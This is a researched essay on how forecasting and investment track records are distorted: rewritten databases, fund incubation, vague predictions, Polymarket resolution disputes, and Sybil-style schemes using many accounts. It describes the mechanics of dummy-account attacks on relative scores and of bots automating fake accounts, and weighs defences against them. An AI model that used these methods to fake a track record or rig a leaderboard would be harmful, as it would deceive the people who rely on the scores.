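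Most of the changes to recommendations came from the brokerage firms themselves. Firms that moved from five grades to three sometimes asked Thomson to restate their old advice on the new scale, and it did. Some firms asked Thomson to remove their records entirely, and it agreed and notified its clients. The researchers found no plot to improve particular analysts' records, but a database whose contributors can rewrite or withdraw their entries does not meet the conditions for a registry.

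Thomson corrected its process, restored missing names and planned a version showing the recommendations as analysts had originally made them. In May 2007 it began giving selected clients guidance about the problem, but only if they asked and signed a non-disclosure agreement.

The researchers could detect all this only because old copies existed. A registry can make such checks easier by publishing a monthly hash of its whole database and adding corrections as new entries instead of overwriting the old ones.

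### How finance polices selective reporting

Investment firms have a strong motive to hide failures, and a manager who runs thirty client accounts will usually have a few excellent ones to advertise. The industry's main response is the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code from CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals.

GIPS requires a firm to group accounts with similar strategies into a "composite" and report their combined return. CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) gives preventing cherry-picking as the purpose. Every real, fee-paying account that belongs to a single client must go into at least one composite, provided the firm has discretion, meaning it is free to carry out its strategy. Larger accounts count for more in the combined return. Suppose a firm runs three accounts with the same strategy:

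| Account | Size | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 18% |
| B | $30 million | 5% |
| C | $60 million | −2% |
| Composite | $100 million | 2.1% |

Without the rule, the firm could advertise 18%. Firms must also show at least five years of results, or every year since the composite began if it is younger, and build up to ten. This makes it harder to show only the good years. The 2020 edition adds that composites may contain only assets the firm actually managed, which excludes backtests.

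That edition also narrowed the rule. Firms used to have to put every real, fee-paying portfolio under their discretion in a composite. CFA Institute's *Ten Takeaways from the GIPS® Standards Conference* (2020) explains that a pooled fund, which can have many investors, now has to go in only if it matches a composite's definition. A firm may therefore close a composite made up entirely of pooled funds if it doesn't offer that strategy to individual clients. Firms must still provide information about all their strategies, but readers may have to put together the overall picture themselves.

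The main gap is that compliance is voluntary, and so is hiring an outside verifier. A "firm" can also be one division of a company if it presents itself as a separate business, according to The Spaulding Group's *Briefly, What Is GIPS*. Each firm writes its own definition of discretion. And since the rule covers fee-paying accounts, a company can try out strategies with its own money, or "incubate" several small funds and market only the survivors.

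Since November 2022, American investment advisers have had to follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's advertising rule, set out in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021). According to a summary by the law firm Chapman, an adviser generally can't advertise the results of only some of its portfolios with substantially the same strategy, although there are exceptions. Nor can it advertise a few investments from a portfolio without providing, or offering to provide promptly, the results of the whole portfolio. For most funds, advertisements must also give returns over one, five and ten years with equal prominence, so an adviser can't show only its best period.

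The SEC's staff have since relaxed one detail. An adviser who advertises the returns of a few selected investments used to have to show them both before fees (gross) and after fees (net). Under guidance from March 2025, which is still in the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), the gross figure is enough if the adviser labels it clearly and shows the whole portfolio's gross and net returns at least as prominently. The portfolio's returns must cover a period that includes the one used for the selected investments. The guidance has no legal force, but it indicates when the staff would not recommend enforcement. The important protection remains, because readers who see the winners also see how the whole portfolio did.

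The rule separately restricts "hypothetical performance", which it defines as results "not actually achieved by any portfolio of the investment adviser". An adviser may use it only under written policies meant to ensure that it is relevant to its likely audience. Backtests and projections can fall into this category, and so can some results built from real trades. Mondaq's *Take Two* gives the example of a company whose funds invested in many industries and which now wants to launch a healthcare fund. It adds up all its past healthcare investments and presents the total as a track record, although no client ever owned that portfolio.

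An investment company can report all its healthcare investments, including the failures, and the record can still be selective if the company picked healthcare because it did well. The same can happen with forecasts. Someone who has predicted elections, wars and share prices for ten years may look at the results and then present only the election forecasts because they were the most accurate. Even a complete election record can be selective in this way, unless the forecaster decided in advance to report elections separately.

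These boundaries remain unsettled. CFA Institute's *SEC Marketing Rule* (2026), slides from a webinar that included an SEC lawyer, lists "track records" assembled from trades across several accounts among the cases advisers need to consider. In October 2026, Almazora's *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* reported that brokers would soon be able to share targeted returns under changes the SEC had approved. A securities lawyer warned that the advertising rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers, would still differ from the SEC's rules for advisers.

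GIPS and the SEC's performance requirements cover investment returns, and neither makes a firm publish a complete list of its economic or market forecasts. The webinar slides give market projections in white papers as an example of material that may not count as an advertisement. A bank can therefore face strict rules about how it presents a fund's returns while its chief economist's forecasts have no comparable record.

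### Does a complete record discourage forecasters?

A permanent list of every mistake gives careful people a reason to stay quiet. A central bank economist may lose more from one widely mocked error than they gain from several unnoticed successes, while an anonymous commentator risks little. A strict registry could therefore drive away some of the best-informed forecasters and keep the reckless ones. Professionals seem to worry about this. Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part, and some brokerage firms had their records removed from I/B/E/S, though possibly for commercial reasons.

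Scoring rules partly address the objection. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance can point to good calibration over a hundred other forecasts, while one who said it "will not happen" has no defence. But this helps only if the audience looks at the whole record, and journalists may still quote the one bad miss.

A registry also doesn't need to include everything a person says. Forecasters can file an agreed set of predictions and still speculate elsewhere, as long as they choose the set in advance and don't later claim credit for lucky remarks outside it. They should be able to stop forecasting while their earlier predictions stay on record, as they can on Metaculus.

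The SEC doesn't require investment advisers to advertise their returns, but those who do must follow its rules on what to include. A similar rule seems reasonable for forecasters. Those who use past successes to sell subscriptions should publish their full records, but a scientist who makes an occasional prediction in an interview needn't. If this requirement deters some subscription sellers, readers lose little.

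Pseudonyms can protect people who want to keep a full record but fear for their jobs. A forecaster can file hundreds of predictions under an invented name, with all the failures visible, and reveal the name to an employer or client later. But readers can't tell whether the same person is running a second account with the opposite predictions.

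## One forecaster behind many accounts

A forecaster could run a thousand accounts that pass for different people, each with a complete and correctly dated record. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. The forecaster can use the accounts to cover every possible set of answers, then show only the account that turned out to be right. Or they can enter the extra accounts in a contest with deliberately bad forecasts, which makes the real account look good by comparison.

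### The account that got everything right

The trick of covering ten yes-or-no questions with 1,024 sealed fingerprints also works with 1,024 accounts on a forecasting platform. Whatever happens, exactly one account gets all ten questions right, ten get nine right, and 45 get eight right. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can therefore choose from 56 accounts with at least eight correct answers. A winning account is more convincing than a fingerprint because the platform vouches that its owner never deleted a forecast.

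If the questions resolve one after another, half the remaining accounts get each question wrong and their owner can abandon them, so the scheme takes 2,046 forecasts instead of 10,240.

The model for this scheme is an old story about a dishonest stockbroker. In the newsletter Breaking Nasdaq's version, a swindler writes to 10,000 people, advising half to buy a stock and the other half to sell it. Once the price has moved, the swindler writes again to the 5,000 who got the right advice, and splits them in half over another stock. After ten rounds, and roughly 20,000 letters, about ten people have received ten correct predictions in a row, and they hand over their savings. Each victim can check the date on every letter they received and knows that none is missing, but cannot see the letters sent to everyone else.

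The scheme may never have been used in a real fraud. In *Betting On Math*, the mathematician Ellenberg reports looking for a case and finding none. The closest was a 2008 television show in which the British magician Derren Brown sent horse-racing tips to thousands of people until one of them was convinced that Brown had a foolproof system. He explained the trick at the end. The scheme takes more recipients with horse races than with stocks, because a race has more than two possible winners. With six runners in each race, guaranteeing one person five correct tips in a row requires starting with 6⁵, or 7,776, people.

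### Mutual funds that start in private

Ellenberg argues that a similar but legal practice, called incubation, is common in finance. An investment company may start several mutual funds with its own money, run them privately for a while, and then open some to the public and close the others. Customers see the track records of the funds that opened and usually never learn that the others existed.

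The closed funds are hard to count because commercial databases mostly leave them out. The finance professor Richard Evans found many of them in the companies' filings with the SEC, using a method he described in *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (2009). He counted a fund as having opened if its returns reached the databases some time after it began and the company owned more than a quarter of it in the meantime. He then searched the same companies' filings for funds that had closed while the company was still a main owner.

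This gave Evans 172 funds that opened and 55 that closed. The opened funds had earned an average of 1.31% a month in private and the closed ones 0.18%, a gap of more than 13 percentage points a year. After he adjusted for risk, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though only 20 of the closed funds had enough data for the two most detailed adjustments. He concluded that companies choose which funds to open by their raw returns because many customers look at those.

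Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that incubated funds outperformed other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk, during incubation. They also attracted more money when they opened to the public, but they no longer outperformed after that. According to the Darden School of Business, where Evans teaches, the study covered 1996 to 2005, when companies incubated almost a quarter of new funds. Evans describes one firm that started about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, and its results as a public fund were mediocre.

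If skill had produced the early returns, they should have lasted. Luck is probably not the only reason they didn't. High returns are also easier to earn in a private fund, because customers don't move money in and out of it and, according to the law article *Star Creation*, some companies subsidise their funds during incubation and stop afterwards.

Real companies are also less ruthless than the stockbroker. In Evans's sample they opened about three-quarters of their incubated funds, although he would have missed any company that closed all of them. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found the average incubated fund beat others by up to 3.41% a year, but many of the funds companies released had done worse than others during incubation. Companies tended to release these weak funds in categories that were attracting a lot of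 money, and incubated them for longer, which suggests they were waiting for a good spell to show customers.

*Star Creation* calls for the SEC to make companies disclose how they selected the funds, or to ban incubation outright. Evans instead prefers teaching investors to judge funds by better measures. His own results suggest this may not be enough on its own, since investors did send more money to the incubated funds.

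Evans found that researchers can remove the bias by ignoring a fund's early record, or everything before it received the ticker symbol investors use to look it up, but not by ignoring small funds. The same correction suits forecasters. If a stranger reveals today that they own a pseudonymous account with an excellent history, readers can treat that history as a reason for interest and start scoring from today.

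### Dummy accounts and relative scores

A relative score depends on who else answers the question, so a forecaster can improve it by adding worse forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out this weakness in Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a platform run by a Washington research centre. They define a relative Brier score as the forecaster's Brier score minus the average of everyone else's. As with the ordinary Brier score, lower is better.

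Suppose Fay and four rivals answer a question and each gets a Brier score of 0.10. Fay's relative score is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. Now Fay adds five dummy accounts that say 90% for an event that doesn't happen, so each scores 0.81. The average of the nine other accounts is

(4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.81) / 9 = 0.494,

and Fay's relative score becomes 0.10 − 0.494, or about −0.39. Her forecast is exactly the same as before.

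Using the median of the other scores instead of the mean looks like an obvious fix, because a few extreme values don't move a median.

| Fay's dummy accounts | Relative score using the mean | Relative score using the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 5 | −0.39 | −0.71 |

The median protects the score completely as long as there are fewer dummies than rivals. Once the dummies outnumber the rivals, the median is a dummy's score, and Fay gains more than she would with the mean. On a question with 100 honest rivals, five dummies would move her score by only 0.03 with the mean and not at all with the median. The median therefore works well against dummies on popular questions but poorly on obscure ones.

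Fay doesn't need to know the answer in advance. If half of her dummies forecast 0% and the other half forecast 100%, their Brier scores average 0.50 whatever happens. Suppose she knows nothing about the question, forecasts 50% herself and adds six such dummies. Her own Brier score is 0.25, far worse than her rivals' 0.10, but the average of the ten other accounts is 0.34. Her relative score is therefore −0.09, which makes her look better than average.

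Scores based on the logarithm are easier to game this way, because they can penalize one terrible forecast so heavily. Suppose Fay and her four rivals all say 90% and the event happens, so that all their Metaculus-style peer scores are 0. One dummy account that said 0.1% for as long as the question was open would raise Fay's peer score to +136. If the event had not happened, the dummy would have been right and Fay would have scored −46, but she gave that only a 10% chance.

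The dummies help Fay's rivals on the same questions just as much. All five of them end up with −0.39 in the first example, so she gains nothing over them. She does gain on a leaderboard that averages scores over different questions, because forecasters who answer other questions have no dummies there to help them. As Sempere and Lawsen note, the attack therefore helps most when someone's choice of questions is relatively unusual. Comparing two forecasters only on questions that both answered removes the advantage.

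Sempere and Lawsen present all this as a possibility and don't accuse anyone of doing it. The known problem on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has been simpler. New accounts came with free play money, so users could open extra accounts and transfer the balances to their main one. Manifold bans people it catches doing this. It also lets anyone create a market on any question, so a user could set up an obscure market and win play money from their own dummy accounts.

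One reason for the lack of famous cases may be that there has been little to win. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* argues that Metaculus rankings are meaningful largely because nobody cares enough to exploit them. Its author wished that Wall Street firms would consider guaranteeing interviews to people on the leaderboards, but thought the systems were too weak to survive real-world consequences.

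Under Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025), the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates may contact strong performers about a job. The tournament also had a $30,000 prize pool and ranked people by peer score, so the reasons to cheat are growing.

### What each defence costs

The most common defence is a rule that each person may enter a competition only once, as in the general competition rules of Metaculus (2025). Under those rules, anyone who enters more often by using extra email addresses, identities or devices loses all their entries and faces disqualification. People also can't share an account or compete as a team under one unless the competition's own rules allow it.

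The rule against multiple accounts barely burdens honest forecasters, but violations can be hard to detect. Two flatmates who share an internet connection can look like one person, and a careful person can use several devices to pass as two. Metaculus disqualifies people at its sole discretion, so a forecaster it wrongly suspects has little protection. Metaculus also concedes in the Bridgewater terms that it can't guarantee its users' identities.

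Metaculus can require proof of identity, tax forms and bank details before it pays a prize, which stops one person from collecting under several names. But these checks don't catch Fay's dummy accounts, which lose on purpose and never claim a prize, or the 1,023 accounts that failed so that one could have a perfect record. To stop either trick with identity checks, a platform would have to check everyone at sign-up, including the many people who only want to try a few questions.

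A $5 entry fee would bring the cost of 1,024 accounts to $5,120, but Fay's five dummy accounts would cost only $25. The fee would also keep out students and casual forecasters, who are most of the people a platform wants to discover. Metaculus charges nothing, and its rules describe its competitions as tests of skill, perhaps because a paid contest with cash prizes can look like gambling.

Requiring forecasters to stake money does little against the stockbroker's method, even though bad forecasts then lose money. Suppose each of the 1,024 accounts starts with $10 and bets its whole balance at even odds on each of the ten questions in turn. At the end, one account holds $10,240 and the rest are empty. The owner has lost only the trading fees and can now show strangers an account that turned $10 into $10,240. Traders with several wallets can do the same.

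A minimum record length works much better against lucky accounts, because each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of accounts needed to cover every combination of answers. Covering 10 questions takes 1,024 accounts, 20 takes about a million and 30 takes about a billion. A cheat who doesn't need a perfect record can use far fewer, since about one in 50 accounts guessing at random gets at least 15 out of 20 right. A minimum length also makes good newcomers wait before anyone takes them seriously.

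Length requirements also help with relative scores if the platform applies them to the comparison group. The platform could calculate the average using only people who have answered, say, 50 questions. New users would still get a score, but their forecasts wouldn't affect anyone else's score. Fay would then have to answer 50 questions with each dummy account before it was useful.

The remaining option is to allow extra accounts but require their owners to declare them. Some people have good reasons for a second account. In a student contest that the RAND Corporation sponsored, Metaculus (2025) let people who already had an account open another with their school email address, as long as they forecast in the contest only from that one. A link between the two accounts would help readers of the new one find the older record. Disclosure is little trouble for an honest forecaster, but cheats can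 keep quiet, so the requirement is useful mainly for defining what counts as cheating.

Social media sites, where most pundits make their predictions, have looser rules on multiple accounts. X has allowed each user up to ten accounts for different purposes. Eight are enough to cover every combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions, though this would stretch the meaning of "different purposes".

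### Bots and cheap fake forecasters

Bots complicate a limit of one account per person, because a builder may reasonably want to test several versions of a program. Metaculus allowed only one bot per person or team in its 2024 bot tournament. The Spring 2026 edition of its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* limited each user to one bot that could win a prize, which left room for others that couldn't. Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots in that tournament, as open comparisons between systems.

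Entering 20 bots openly is fine if the builder reports how all 20 did. Advertising only the best one is the same practice as fund incubation, and that bot will probably do worse next season. The limit on prizes helps only if builders must name their main bot before the questions resolve.

Bot tournaments have one defence that human tournaments lack. Builders must be willing to share their code or describe how the bot works, and must let Metaculus staff inspect the code. Staff can therefore find out whether two supposedly separate builders have entered the same program.

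The same technology makes fake human accounts easier to run. Running 50 dummy accounts through a season of 300 questions takes 15,000 forecasts, or 250 hours of work at a minute each. A program can do this unattended, and a language model can write a different comment for every account. Metaculus offers a 30-minute video tutorial that ends with a working bot, and it reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover the running costs of bots in its main seasonal tournament. These are sensible ways to attract honest builders, but they also show how little skill or money it now takes to run an automated forecaster.

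Metaculus normally bars bots from winning prizes in its human competitions but lets people use AI tools, provided that the final forecasts reflect their own decisions. This condition is hard to check. The ban also doesn't remove the reason to run dummy accounts, because a cheat's dummies don't need to win prizes. Defences that relied on the tedium of maintaining many accounts, including minimum record lengths for the comparison group, are weaker than they were a few years ago. Someone might now be able to hide 50 accounts, though a million would still be hard to hide.

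### Pseudonyms and identity checks

Requiring real names everywhere would make Sybil attacks harder, but it would also drive away the people whom pseudonyms protect. Identity checks create a store of personal documents that someone could steal, and they exclude people who lack the required documents.

The two sides of this argument overlap, because a platform needs to know that each person has only one account, but readers don't need to know who that person is. In the RAND contest, the sponsor's forecasting team was to receive participants' registration answers without their names, linked to their public scores. Metaculus would contact the winners first and introduce them to the team only if they agreed. But everyone who entered the Bridgewater tournament consented to Metaculus giving the fund their name and email address. An analyst at a rival fund might enter a contest on the first terms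 but not on the second.

A private check by the platform therefore seems best for contests with substantial prizes or jobs attached, though forecasters must trust the platform with their identity. For ordinary questions with nothing at stake, the harm from driving forecasters away by checking everyone would probably outweigh the benefit of preventing cheating.

Readers can also protect themselves without knowing a forecaster's name. A long pseudonymous record is hard to fake by covering every outcome, since 40 yes-or-no questions would take about a trillion accounts. With a short record, the reader can ask the forecaster to name the account publicly and then count only the forecasts made afterwards. Someone with 1,024 accounts would have to pick one before knowing the answers, so the others would no longer help. The announcement has to be public, because a cheat could otherwise repeat the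 stockbroker's scheme by naming different accounts to different employers.

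## Predictions too vague to be marked wrong

Even a dated, complete record of one person's predictions is useless if nobody can tell which ones failed. A forecaster who says that the government "could fall" can't be marked wrong whether it falls or survives. Vague wording therefore protects a forecaster as well as deleting failures would, and it can't be detected with an archive or registry because nothing has been removed.

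### Six ways a claim escapes checking

The table gives an invented example of each kind, with a version that strangers could mark.

| How the claim escapes | Example | As a forecast question |
|---|---|---|
| No date | "The pound will fall below the dollar." | Will the Bank of England publish a daily rate below $1.00 to the pound before 1 January 2028? |
| No threshold | "American unemployment will rise sharply." | Will the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of US unemployment for December 2027 be 6.0% or more? |
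| "Could" or "may" | "A big earthquake could hit Tokyo." | Will the Japan Meteorological Agency report an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more centred within 100 km of Tokyo before 1 January 2030? (Forecast: 5%) |
| Undefined term | "Electric cars will be mainstream by 2030." | Will battery-electric cars make up over half of new cars registered in the EU in 2030, according to the carmakers' association ACEA? |
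| Condition that may never occur | "If interest rates reach 10%, America will have a recession." | Will the Federal Reserve's target rate reach 10% before 2029? If so, will US output shrink for two quarters in a row within the next two years? |
| Several claims joined | "Shares will wobble, but patient investors will do well." | Will the S&P 500 fall at least 10% from a peak during 2027? Will it end 2027 higher than it started? |

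The word "could" protects forecasters most from being marked wrong, since almost anything could happen. Adding a deadline and a magnitude to a claim that an earthquake could happen doesn't solve this unless the forecaster also gives a probability.

Conditional claims look bolder than they are, because nobody can mark them wrong until the condition is met. Armstrong and Sotala, who classified predictions about AI, give the example of a 1994 claim by the economist Robin Hanson that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Forecasters can fix this by also giving a probability for the condition, as in the interest-rate example. If rates never reach 10%, the organiser annuls the conditional question but still scores the forecast of whether rates would reach 10%.

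Most people who make vague predictions aren't trying to cheat. Ordinary speech is vague, and a careful scientist may say "could" because they don't know. But readers can't count such predictions in a track record, even when they seem to have come true.

### How likely is a "serious possibility"?

Words for probability are a harder case, because they sound as if they commit the speaker to something. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65%. When he asked members of the board that oversaw the estimates, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin that Collins (2018) quotes in *How likely is “likely”?*

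The attack never came. If "serious possibility" meant 20%, the warning earns a Brier score of 0.04, which is very good. If it meant 80%, the score is 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. On Kent's own reading, the score is 0.42. Forecasters who issue a warning like this can claim credit if the attack comes and, if it doesn't, point out that they called it only a possibility.

Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, imagined an officer briefing colleagues on aerial photographs. The officer states as fact that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, then says it is "almost certainly" military and that it is "possible" its owners will turn it into a strategic base. The last two statements are judgments, and only "almost certainly" gives much idea of the odds. Kent wanted to tie such words to numbers, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points,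 and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. His colleagues did not adopt the scheme.

A later CIA survey, which Wark describes in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions. Wark also notes that intelligence reports use imprecise words for quantities, such as "few" and "several".

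A fixed scale like Kent's works only if readers know it and use it, so giving the number is simpler. Some experts object that "65%" claims more precision than anyone has. But a forecaster who says 65% when the true probability is 60% loses very little under the Brier score, while a reader who takes "serious possibility" to mean 80% instead of 20% may make a very different decision.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

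The inventor Ray Kurzweil has probably done more than any other futurist to invite checking of his forecasts. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded all 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade the predictions. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that he first marked ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then split the book's claims about 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on the forums LessWrong and Reddit. According to a companion post, 18 people signed up and nine did the work. Each received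 the statements in a different random order and marked them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, made a separate assessment.

| Graders | True, correct or nearly so | In between | False or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |

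"In between" means "partially correct" for Kurzweil and "cannot decide" for the volunteers. The volunteers' figures are shares of all the marks they gave, so volunteers who marked more statements count for more, but averaging across the nine volunteers instead made very little difference.

Three predictions show how the graders disagreed. The first was that personal computers would come in many shapes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". A critic called this false. Kurzweil called it true, pointing to phones in shirt pockets, iPods pinned to blouses and computers inside hearing aids. The grade depends on whether a phone in a pocket counts as "embedded" in the shirt, and on how widespread "commonly" means.

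The second was that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil argued that newer chips contain several processors and that each processor is a computer, so people would soon pass a dozen and arguably already had. A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that a chip with several processors is still one computer. The commenter also suspected that Kurzweil used "typical" for things that are merely unsurprising and "common" for things that are on sale at all.

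The third prediction was that telephones would translate speech. Critics marked it wrong, and Kurzweil conceded that no such phones were on sale in June 2009. By December, however, translation apps were popular on several kinds of phone. The prediction was reasonably clear, and Kurzweil seems to have the better case.

Even the number of predictions depended on the grader. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 in the same book and judged 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. He later counted 147, and Armstrong counted 172. Splitting a passage into separate predictions can raise or lower the score. One passage predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got a point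 for predicting that local roads would change little. But if three claims depend on a fourth that fails, splitting them counts one mistake four times.

### Wording or self-interest?

Kurzweil's figure is 44 percentage points above that of Armstrong's volunteers. Eight of those points, or 12 predictions, come from his counting a prediction as "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true. He justified this on the grounds that the book made predictions for decades, not years.

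Vague wording probably accounts for more. About 59% of the volunteers' marks were a plain "true" or "false", and the other 41% expressed some doubt. If "weakly true" and "weakly false" marks were about equally common, settling every doubt in Kurzweil's favour would raise the volunteers' figure from 42% to just under 70%. On that rough assumption, wording that the volunteers found doubtful explains at most 27 of the 44 points. The remaining 17 or so come from predictions that the volunteers were sure had failed and Kurzweil thought had not.

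Self-interest doesn't explain the whole 17-point gap. A grader can be sure that "computer" means a laptop while Kurzweil is just as sure that it includes a music player. The volunteers may also have missed products that were already on sale, or given Kurzweil less benefit of the doubt because they distrusted him. The two outside groups differed by 12 points, although neither was grading its own work. Still, all the outside graders put Kurzweil at half right or less. So did Alex Knapp of Forbes, who found most of the 2009 predictions wrong, according to The New Atlantis. Kurzweil's stake in the result probably explains part of the gap.

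A better test would hide the author's name from the graders and show half of them each prediction with its meaning reversed. If most graders in one half agreed that a technology was "common" and most in the other half agreed that it was "not common", the wording would be too vague to grade.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy. He thought even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, because the predictions were not simple yes-or-no guesses. When a commenter asked what the chance rate was, Armstrong had no good way to calculate one for such varied and ambiguous claims. Vague predictions are thus hard to compare with chance as well as hard to mark. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) found that Kurzweil's predictions for that year did worse, with more than half strongly wrong.

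### What good resolution criteria contain

Another disputed prediction was that most portable computers would have no keyboard by 2009. Kurzweil counted it as correct because music players, cameras and phones are portable computers. One of Armstrong's volunteers listed it among the claims marked true, while a commenter objected that laptops have keyboards and that phones don't replace them. A few extra lines in 1999 could have prevented the argument:

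- The answer comes from a named source, such as the market researcher IDC's figures for worldwide sales in 2009.
- The event must happen by the end of 2009, and the figures must appear by 30 June 2010.
- Laptops, tablets and phones that can run software chosen by the user count as portable computers. Music players and cameras don't. A keyboard that appears on a touchscreen doesn't count as a keyboard.
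- If IDC stops publishing the figures, the judge uses those of its competitor Gartner. If neither exists, the judge annuls the question.
- The judge is someone named in advance who has no money or reputation riding on the answer.

The fallback matters most for long-range questions, because companies close, agencies change their statistics, and designers of AI tests replace old tests with new versions.

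The second item has two dates because an event can happen before a deadline and be confirmed after it. Traders on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency prediction market, bet on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. A company filing released after the deadline showed that it had. On 1 June Polymarket added a note that confirmation from outside the period did not count, and the market settled as "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. Either counting or excluding later confirmation would have been reasonable if traders had known the rule from the start.

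Single undefined words cause the same trouble. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over whether Polymarket's own American site was "live" when only a small group of testers could use it. Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026) reports that traders were arguing in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement for "permanent" peace.

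### Did Volodymyr Zelensky wear a suit?

The best-known case concerns the clothes of Ukraine's president, who had worn military-style dress since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. When a reporter at the White House asked him in February 2025 why he wasn't wearing a suit, he replied that he would wear a *kostium* after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* points out that the Ukrainian word can mean a business suit, a uniform or a matching outfit.

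Polymarket then offered bets on whether Zelensky would wear a suit before July. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rules. Someone had to photograph or film Zelensky in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, Eastern Time, and release the images in the same period. The images had to be authentic, with no AI or video editing. The outcome depended on "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules did not define a suit or specify how many news outlets make a consensus. Struct's *Zelenskyy puts on a suit* records an earlier and much smaller market that relied on the images themselves.

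On 28 May Zelensky met the German chancellor in Berlin in a structured black jacket, dark trousers and black shoes, without a tie. The New York Times called it a black suit, but few other outlets described the clothes, according to Polymarket Guide's *The Berlin Proposal*. On 24 June he wore the same outfit to a NATO summit, and this time several headlines used the word "suit". 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that a community-run Polymarket account posted "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night".

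Polymarket's staff do not normally settle such disputes. The company hands them to UMA, a crypto project, and Polymarket's *Resolution* sets out the current procedure:

1. Anyone can propose an answer by putting up a deposit, typically $750.
2. Anyone else can challenge it within two hours by putting up the same amount.
3. A first challenge leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges that too, the question goes to people who own UMA's digital tokens.
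4. After one or two days of debate on the chat service Discord, the owners vote for about two days.

Each person's voting power depends on how many tokens they have committed. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes:

| Dispute | Winning answer | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.7% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.8% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.3% |

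The market settled as "No" on 8 July, after traders had exchanged $242 million of shares.

Either answer was defensible. Voters could choose "No" because the jacket lacked obvious lapels and the press had not clearly agreed on a description, or "Yes" because several reputable outlets had used the word and the rules asked for nothing more specific. Because the wording was open, the decision was up to them.

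UMA rewards voters who give the correct answer and penalises those who are wrong or absent, according to its documentation. But the vote itself determines which answer is correct, so a voter who wants the reward does best by choosing whatever most of the voting power will probably choose. The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet* notes that UMA's voters had already decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. Anyone trying to guess the majority therefore had good reason to say "No" again. Voters submit sealed choices and reveal them later, which stops them from copying one another directly but not from following a precedent.

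Some who lost money alleged that large token owners had rigged the result, but they offered no proof. Voters do sometimes have the conflict of interest they described. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had bet on the outcome, and in most disputes the ten largest accounts held over half the voting power. One voter who admitted to judging his own bets argued that people without a stake know too little to judge well. Kalshi, a rival exchange under American regulation, decides disputes itself, so losers can complain to a named company.

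A badly worded question can distort track records as well as lose people money, because forecasters are partly predicting how the judge will rule. Suppose Gil expected Zelensky to appear in a tailored black jacket and gave "Yes" 90%, while Hana expected only field jackets and gave it 10%. Gil was right about the clothes, but the question resolved "No", so his Brier score is 0.81 and Hana's is 0.01.

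### Do precise questions miss what matters?

According to Polymarket Guide, a bet on whether Zelensky would wear a suit was really a bet on peace, because he had linked the two. Few traders cared about details like lapels, but the outcome depended on them. Critics of precise forecasting see this as its basic weakness, because people want to know whether a war will end or a technology will change their lives, and organisers can only count stand-ins for those things.

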